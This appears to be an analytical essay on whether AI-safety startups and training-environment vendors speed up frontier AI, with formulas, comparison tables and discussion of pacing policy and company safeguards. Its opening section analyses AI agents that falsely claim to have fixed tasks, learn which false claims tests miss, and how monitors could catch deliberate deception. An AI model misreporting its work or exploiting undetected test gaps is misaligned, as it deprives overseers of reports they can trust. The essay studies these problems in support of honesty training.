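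An honesty environment could give 1 for a sound fix, 0 for an admission of failure and −1 for a false claim. In a batch with an average score of −0.125, subtracting the average gives sound fixes +1.125, admissions +0.125 and false claims −0.875, so training favours admitting failure over making false claims.

More generally, let *c* be the penalty for a false claim and *p* the chance that the model's fix is right. Claiming success earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which beats the 0 for an admission only if

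*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

With a penalty of 1, the model should claim success when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% sure. With no penalty, it should always claim success.

If the tests miss a bug, the model gets full marks for a false claim and learns which kinds of false claims go undetected. A high penalty could also teach the model to give up on hard tasks, so the builder has to check that the model still solves as many tasks as before.

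Researchers disagree about whether selling such environments is a good idea. One thinks it does more good than harm, though it helps less than most technical safety work. This researcher points out that careless falsehoods make deliberate deception hard to spot. Suppose agents do a million tasks a day and wrongly claim success in 5% of them. A monitor that catches every false claim would raise 50,000 alarms a day, too many for people to investigate. If training cut the rate to 0.1%, there would be 1,000 alarms a day, and a deliberate lie would be much easier to find.

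Honest models are also more useful, including for AI research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested would have saved a researcher time if they had admitted that their experiments were inadequate. One researcher tentatively suggested that honesty might help safety research more than capabilities research, where false results are easier to spot, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

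One of the two main objections is that visible failures slow AI down and alert the public, so fixing them makes labs look more careful than they are. Supporters of honesty training reply that a lab can add honesty training environments after any embarrassing incident anyway, and that we learn more about the deeper problem from an incident that happens despite good training.

The other objection is that most "honesty" environments would be general training under a more appealing name. One critic's example was an environment that teaches a model to look things up on Wikipedia. Its maker could say it reduces false statements, but it mainly trains the model to search, and a lab would buy it for that reason.

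Before selling an environment meant to teach honesty, a vendor could check whether it mostly does that. The vendor could train one copy of an open model in it and another copy in an ordinary environment with the same tasks, then compare both on tests of honesty and general ability. If the first copy bluffs less than the second but is no better at coding or search, the environment mostly teaches honesty. If both copies improve equally at everything, the environment provides ordinary capability training.

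## What separates products that accelerate frontier AI from those that do not

A vendor that tested its honesty environments this way would find out what they teach a model. The vendor still wouldn't know whether the environments speed up frontier research, because that also depends on who buys them, what the buyers would have used instead, and what the vendor builds next. The table compares the eight main cases on these points.

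| Product | Main users | What it improves | Do the gains reach AI research? | How easily could a lab replace it? | Who pays for the next version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's coding tasks | Leading labs | Training material | Probably, since research involves a lot of programming | Only partly, because good tasks are scarce | Leading labs |
| Halluminate's finance tasks | Leading labs | Training material | A little, through practice with long records and changing instructions | Fairly easily, by hiring bankers to write tasks | Leading labs |
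| Scaffolds for ARC-AGI puzzles | Anyone with access to a model | Results from existing models | Not from puzzles alone | Very easily, by waiting for the next model | Customers whose tasks models still do badly |
| Cursor | Programmers | Engineers' time and, later, its owner's models | Yes, for the coding part of research | Easily as an editor, less easily as a source of coding data | Programmers, then SpaceX |
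| AlphaEvolve | Google's engineers | Training code and use of chips | Yes, directly | The method is easy to copy, but Google's problems and graders are not | Google and its cloud customers |
| Elicit | Academics and drug companies | Time spent reading | Hardly | Easily for AI research, less easily for medicine | Mostly drug companies |
| Coordinal's research agents | Safety researchers | Most steps of an experiment | Yes, with a new prompt and a new test | Easily, since coding products soon had similar tools | Unknown, as it never had enough customers |
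| PostTrainBench | Evaluators and labs | Measurement, and possibly training material | Yes, since the tasks are AI research | Easily, since labs can write similar tasks | Labs, if anyone sells such tasks for training |

Most of these entries are judgements. Only AlphaEvolve has a published figure for its effect on training a frontier model, and Google measured that itself.

No single column is enough to sort the products. Mechanize and Halluminate sell to the same kind of customer, but Mechanize's coding tasks probably do more for AI research than Halluminate's finance tasks. AlphaEvolve and autoresearch use much the same method, but on very different training code. Elicit and Coordinal both set out to help careful researchers, but Coordinal's agents could do far more of an AI researcher's job.

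### Six questions about a new product

The differences between the cases suggest what to ask about a product that isn't in the table.

1. Could a leading lab use the output in its next training run or in its researchers' daily work? Elicit's reviews of medical papers are valuable, but an AI lab has little use for them. Sales to trailing labs also matter less here, because they mainly help a follower catch up.
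2. How much of the lab's work would improve? AlphaEvolve's much faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1%.
3. Do the gains carry over to AI research? Leading labs buy Halluminate's tasks, but nobody has measured how much practice at due diligence helps a model run an experiment.
4. How soon would the lab have had something as good? A lab's own product overtook the best ARC-AGI-2 scaffold in about two months. Mechanize is harder to judge, because it had plenty of rivals but Google still discussed a very high price for its staff and technology.
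5. What would someone have to change to use it for capabilities research? With Coordinal's agents, they would need a new prompt and a new test. With PostTrainBench they would hardly need to change anything.
6. Who will pay for the next version? Cursor began by selling an editor to programmers, and four years later it belonged to a company that wanted its help to advance frontier AI. Elicit's revenue took it towards drug companies instead.

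A startup might sell software for restarting crashed training runs. A leading lab could use it at once, and transfer isn't an issue because the software works on the lab's own runs. If crashes waste 5% of training compute and the software saves half of that, it saves 2.5%. If the lab's own tools would have saved 80% as much, the startup adds a saving of 0.5%. By Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb for training efficiency, that is a one-time gain of about 16 hours of AI progress. The startup's best customers will be the companies with the largest training runs, so it will probably design the next version for them. It could sell much the same code to weather services, which also run long jobs on expensive computers, and that would change the answer to the question about revenue.

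### An estimate for a supplier

For a company that sells labs an ingredient of training, such as environments, a rough estimate requires three numbers. They are the share *s* of frontier progress that comes from the ingredient, the company's share *f* of the ingredient, and the replacement share *q*:

months gained per year = 12 × *s* × *f* × (1 − *q*).

If *s* is 20%, *f* is 2% and *q* is 70%, the result is 0.0144 months, or about 10 hours a year. All the values here are invented because no lab has published the real ones. In the table, one value changes at a time while the other two stay the same, except in the last row.

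| Value that changes | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of progress from environments | 5 hours (if 10%) | 21 hours (if 40%) |
| Company's share of environments | 3 hours (if 0.5%) | 2.2 days (if 10%) |
| Replacement | 2 hours (if 95%) | 1.5 days (if 0%) |
| All three | 13 minutes | 15 days |

The formula's highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 1,600, so it is too imprecise to determine how much a particular supplier accelerates AI. It is more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people arguing about a vendor may agree that environments are important and disagree only about whether rivals could match that vendor. They could then check how quickly labs that lost a supplier found another.

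The company's market share can understate its share of useful tasks. A firm with $60 million in sales would have 2% of a $3 billion market, but if all its tasks are useful and half of its rivals' are not, it would supply almost 4% of the useful tasks.

Replacement also changes over time. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, points out that investment in an application may only displace work the market would have paid for anyway, but that the market may take a year or two to adjust. If rivals can't match a supplier at all for six months but match it completely after that, replacement averages 75% over two years. That average could be misleading for a product that matters most at a particular moment.

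### An estimate for a research tool

A tool that makes researchers more productive needs a different formula, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the labour that goes into it. If everyone's productivity rises by a fraction *g*, progress goes faster by a factor of

(1 + *g*)^*p*,

where *p* measures how strongly progress depends on labour. Suppose a tool makes all researchers at the leading labs 10% more productive and *p* is 0.4. Since 1.1^0.4 is 1.039, progress is 3.9% faster, which is worth about 14 days a year. If other tools would have provided 90% of that benefit, 1.4 days remain. These values are illustrative too. The next table gives the days gained per year before any replacement.

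| Productivity gain | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 | 25 |
| 50% | 31 | 64 | 120 |

At 90% replacement, every figure falls to a tenth of its size, and at 50% to half. Leading labs have good tools of their own, so the estimate often depends more on replacement than on any other factor.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives two reasons for expecting *p* to be less than 1. Research needs compute as well as labour, and people working in parallel partly duplicate or obstruct each other's work. The paper's model multiplies two numbers to get *p*, one for each effect, so a *p* of 0.4 could come from 0.6 for the importance of labour and about 0.67 for crowding.

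Their forecast gives a rough check on the value of 0.4. They imagine AI that replaces every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. If *p* were constant, the median would imply a value of about 0.3, and the range 0.1 to 0.5. For a 10% gain, *p* could be higher, because a small increase in labour is less likely to run into a shortage of compute.

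Davidson and Houlden also assume that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more compute. Making researchers more productive mainly improves the software, so the gain of 14 days might be only about 7.

Evidence on the importance of compute is limited. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labour can substitute for research compute. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, which suggests that better tools for researchers could speed up research a lot. But this result depends on the model's assumptions. If progress requires experiments at the scale of the largest AI models, compute could remain a bottleneck however productive researchers are.

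### What the estimates leave out

Neither formula includes the feedback loop from better AI to faster research. Cunningham and colleagues measure its strength as a product of three numbers, here called *m*. Even if *m* is below the threshold of 1, feedback makes a gain larger. A gain of one day leads to another *m* days, which lead to another *m*² days, and so on. In total, the one day grows to roughly

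1 / (1 − *m*) days.

If each index point adds 9% more research effort, the figure from Anthropic's survey, *m* is about 0.6 and one day becomes 2.4 days. If each point adds 2% to 4%, the range from METR's survey, one day becomes only 1.15 to 1.35 days. The extra gains would also take time to arrive.

Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this financial loop to be slower in the economy as a whole, but say it is obviously already operating inside AI firms.

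Both formulas also represent frontier progress as one quantity. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become excellent at optimising code, where results are easy to check, while improving much more slowly at messier work with less data. AlphaEvolve mainly contributes to narrow capabilities and Halluminate to broad ones, so a month of progress can refer to different capabilities for the two products.

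Competition can add to a supplier's effect, and the spread of its methods can add even more. Suppose environments account for 20% of AI progress. If rivals copied a supplier's way of building graders and this made the rivals' tasks 1% more useful, it would bring AI forward by about 17 hours a year. That is more than the 10 hours from the supplier's own tasks, although the rivals might have found the same method themselves.

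A supplier can also slow AI down by hiring people who would otherwise have worked at a lab. Forethought mentions this effect, which discussions of startups often leave out. Suppose a supplier employs 30 engineers who would all have joined leading labs with 3,000 researchers between them. Losing 1% of their researchers would slow the labs by about 0.4%, or a day and a half per year, if *p* is 0.4. If the labs made up for 70% of the loss by hiring other people, the slowdown would be about 10 hours, which cancels the gain from the supplier's tasks. These numbers are invented, so this isn't evidence that small suppliers are harmless, but it does mean that when a supplier's effect is very small, it is uncertain whether it speeds AI up or slows it down.

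### Capabilities externalities

AI safety researchers faced a similar problem before there was a large market for environments. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externalities" for increases in general capability that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. Suppose two training methods both raise a model's score for resisting misuse from 60 to 80. The first leaves the model's score on ordinary tasks at 70, while the second raises it to 78. The first is more clearly a safety improvement, because a more capable model can be either safer or more dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure both scores and show that they have improved the balance between safety and capabilities.

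They also provide a questionnaire in which researchers describe one way their work could hasten general capabilities and say whether it helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning, research or recursive self-improvement. Coordinal's agents would clearly raise concerns under these questions. So would Elicit, which helps people reason and do research but probably speeds up AI development very little. The questionnaire doesn't cover who the customers are or what they would otherwise use, so it suits a research paper better than a company.

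The paper's division of truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty is more useful to vendors of honesty environments. A model is accurate if its beliefs are correct, calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure, and honest if it reports what it believes. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard accuracy as a general capability and advise safety researchers to work on the other two. The environment that teaches a model to look things up on Wikipedia would mostly improve accuracy.

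One objection is that avoiding externalities shouldn't be a goal in itself. A project that produces ten units of safety progress and one of capabilities may be better than a project that produces one unit of safety progress and none of capabilities. On this view, the value of a project is

safety progress − *X* × acceleration,

where *X* is the amount of safety progress worth giving up to avoid a month of acceleration. This seems right to me as arithmetic, but people who disagree about the danger of AI will choose very different values of *X*. It also makes an estimate of the acceleration necessary, however rough.

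### Safety tests that measure general capability

A company may cite better scores on a safety test as evidence that its product makes models safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether such tests measure anything apart from general capability. They combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated the correlation between each safety test's ranking of the models and the capability ranking. For scale, maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

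Scores on several safety tests correlated strongly with models' general capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match people's preferences, and 77.7% for GPQA, which researchers use to study how people can supervise very capable models. A developer could improve both scores just by training a larger model. For three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation was between −28% and −43%, so more capable models tended to do worse.

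The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error, another common measure, had only 20.1%. If one model is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated and have a calibration error of zero. But because the Brier score also rewards being right, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. A vendor that wants to prove its environment teaches calibration should therefore report the calibration error.

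Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which tests track capability. People had made similar arguments for older tests with misleading text and for newer jailbreak tests, yet one of the older tests had an 81.5% correlation with capability. This is a problem for any checklist, including the six questions, because people often have only a plausible argument about whether gains carry over to research.

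However, a correlation across models doesn't measure what one product does. An environment could improve a model's GPQA score without making it better at anything else, or it could improve the model's resistance to jailbreaks along with its coding. Comparing two copies of a model, as suggested for honesty environments, would give more direct evidence. The models in the study are also old now, so the exact correlations may have changed.

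### Choosing what to speed up

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up tools that help people foresee problems, such as AI forecasting; tools that help them cooperate, such as automated negotiation; and tools for specific dangers, such as screening for new pandemic viruses.

Forethought considers negotiation tools peripheral to AI progress. They can affect its pace only by attracting investment or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and both effects are probably small. But automating research in one field may help to automate research in others. For tools that do this, Forethought recommends comparing the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later.

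Timing can make a small gain valuable. If a tool for monitoring AI agents would arrive two months after the first model that needs it, a company that speeds up the tool by three months gets it ready a month before the model. Bringing the model forward by 1.4 days would barely shorten that lead, but bringing it forward by a month would eliminate it.

How much a company can speed up a tool's development depends on who else wants the tool. Forethought thinks a company may be able to speed up applications with obvious commercial value by only weeks or months, but neglected ones by many months or even years. This gives founders a reason to choose products that the market undersupplies, which also tend to be products that leading labs aren't eager to buy.

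Forethought's recommended methods include collecting specialised data, writing good graders and building scaffolds. Mechanize and the scaffold companies do the same kinds of work. A product's subject and customers therefore matter more than the method. For example, a grader for virus-screening software does little for AI research, while a grader for training code could do a lot.

### Moving resources out of automated research

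Unlike a founder's choices, which affect one product, a policy could affect every supplier at once. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, tried to make the idea of pacing more precise in its response, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026).

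Under its proposal, the government and AI companies would decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff to running existing models for customers, developing new applications, and making models safer or society more resilient.

IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to draw up guidelines for pacing AI research in advance, because a rushed response to a crisis could be much worse. It gives a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. IFP doesn't claim that automation justifies pacing research now, and it says that paced research could still be much faster than today's.

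IFP sets five criteria for policies in the meantime. They should:

- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm,
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible,
- cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks turn out to be small,
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

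The proposal handles the problem of replacement better than a single vendor's restraint can. When one vendor stops selling to labs, its rivals fill much of the gap, but no supplier can do that when a lab itself moves compute out of risky research. Other labs could still overtake it, so the thresholds would have to apply to all of them, and each would want proof that the others were complying. IFP therefore devotes several of its recommendations to technology for verifying what companies do with their chips. *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper that Clark summarises, supports this concern. In its model of two competing firms, the race always ends in disaster if they trust each other too little.

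Much of the money moved out of risky research would probably go to applications, at least at first. A tenth of OpenAI's projected $19 billion R&D compute budget for 2026 would be $1.9 billion, which is 19 times the most that Marius Hobbhahn thought an automated safety effort could usefully spend on compute, though several such efforts could use more. Applications also earn money that a lab could later spend on research, so the shift might delay risky research without permanently reducing it.

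Someone would also have to decide what counts as risky. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers write training code and run experiments much as capabilities agents would. A threshold based on the amount of research that agents do would include both kinds of agents, while exempting safety research would require someone to check what the agents were working on.

### Safeguards a company can adopt

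Without such a policy, restraint is up to individual companies. A founder can refuse certain customers, restrict what the licence allows, choose a legal form that protects the mission, or stick to subjects of little use to frontier labs. Each of these can work while the founder is in charge, but the company may later have a different owner.

The simplest policy is to refuse to sell to leading labs. In the supplier example, this would remove the whole gain of 10 hours a year. But a supplier that already earns $60 million a year from labs would have to give up nearly all its revenue, so the policy is much easier to adopt before the first sale. It also has to cover resellers, since a data company could buy the tasks and pass them on to labs. A new owner can drop the policy immediately, and a lab that buys the supplier can use the tasks without becoming a customer.

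A licence can let a company sell more widely while forbidding customers to train general models on the product. This restriction is hard to enforce, as OpenAI found when xAI broke its terms. Selling the company wouldn't normally release existing customers from their licences, but the new owner could use the product however it liked and offer customers looser terms. If the company instead publishes the product under an open licence, later owners can't take back the copies or stop a lab from using them.

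Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, examines the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic and doubts some founders' hope that an unusual legal form will hold a company to its purpose. Weiss argues that when outsiders with no financial stake are given control, they often lack the expertise to use it, or lack leverage because investors and partners control the money and compute the company needs to survive. A small supplier needs less money and compute than a leading lab, so its outside directors might have more leverage.

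Limits on investors' profits are also easy to get round. A technology company may invest to gain early access to a product or its staff, and a cap on its financial return doesn't remove that incentive. Weiss adds that a cap can make investors less willing to give up money now for later benefits, including those of stricter safety standards.

A public benefit corporation, such as Apollo, must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose. According to Weiss, this adds little, because directors of ordinary companies in Delaware, where most startups register, already have wide discretion to consider safety. The form allows a company to refuse a profitable order for RL environments but doesn't require it to. Unusual structures may also put off investors and employees.

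None of these forms prevents a sale by itself. An independent trust or nonprofit would need the power to veto a sale, and enough money of its own to use that power when the company was running out of cash. Even that might not be enough. Google didn't have to buy Mechanize, because it could hire the people and negotiate a licence for the technology. The veto would also have to cover licences, and no company can permanently stop its employees from leaving.

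Restricting the subject is likely to last longer, because it still limits what a buyer gets if the company is sold. A lab that acquired a company with 10,000 insurance tasks would have little material for training a better AI researcher, even if it dropped the company's policies. The subject has to be one that leading labs don't want much. Halluminate, for example, works only on finance but still depends on those labs for its revenue. A lab that bought the insurance company would also get a team that knows how to write sound graders, and could assign it to coding tasks the following week. But the team would have to build those tasks from scratch, and the lab could have hired similar people elsewhere.
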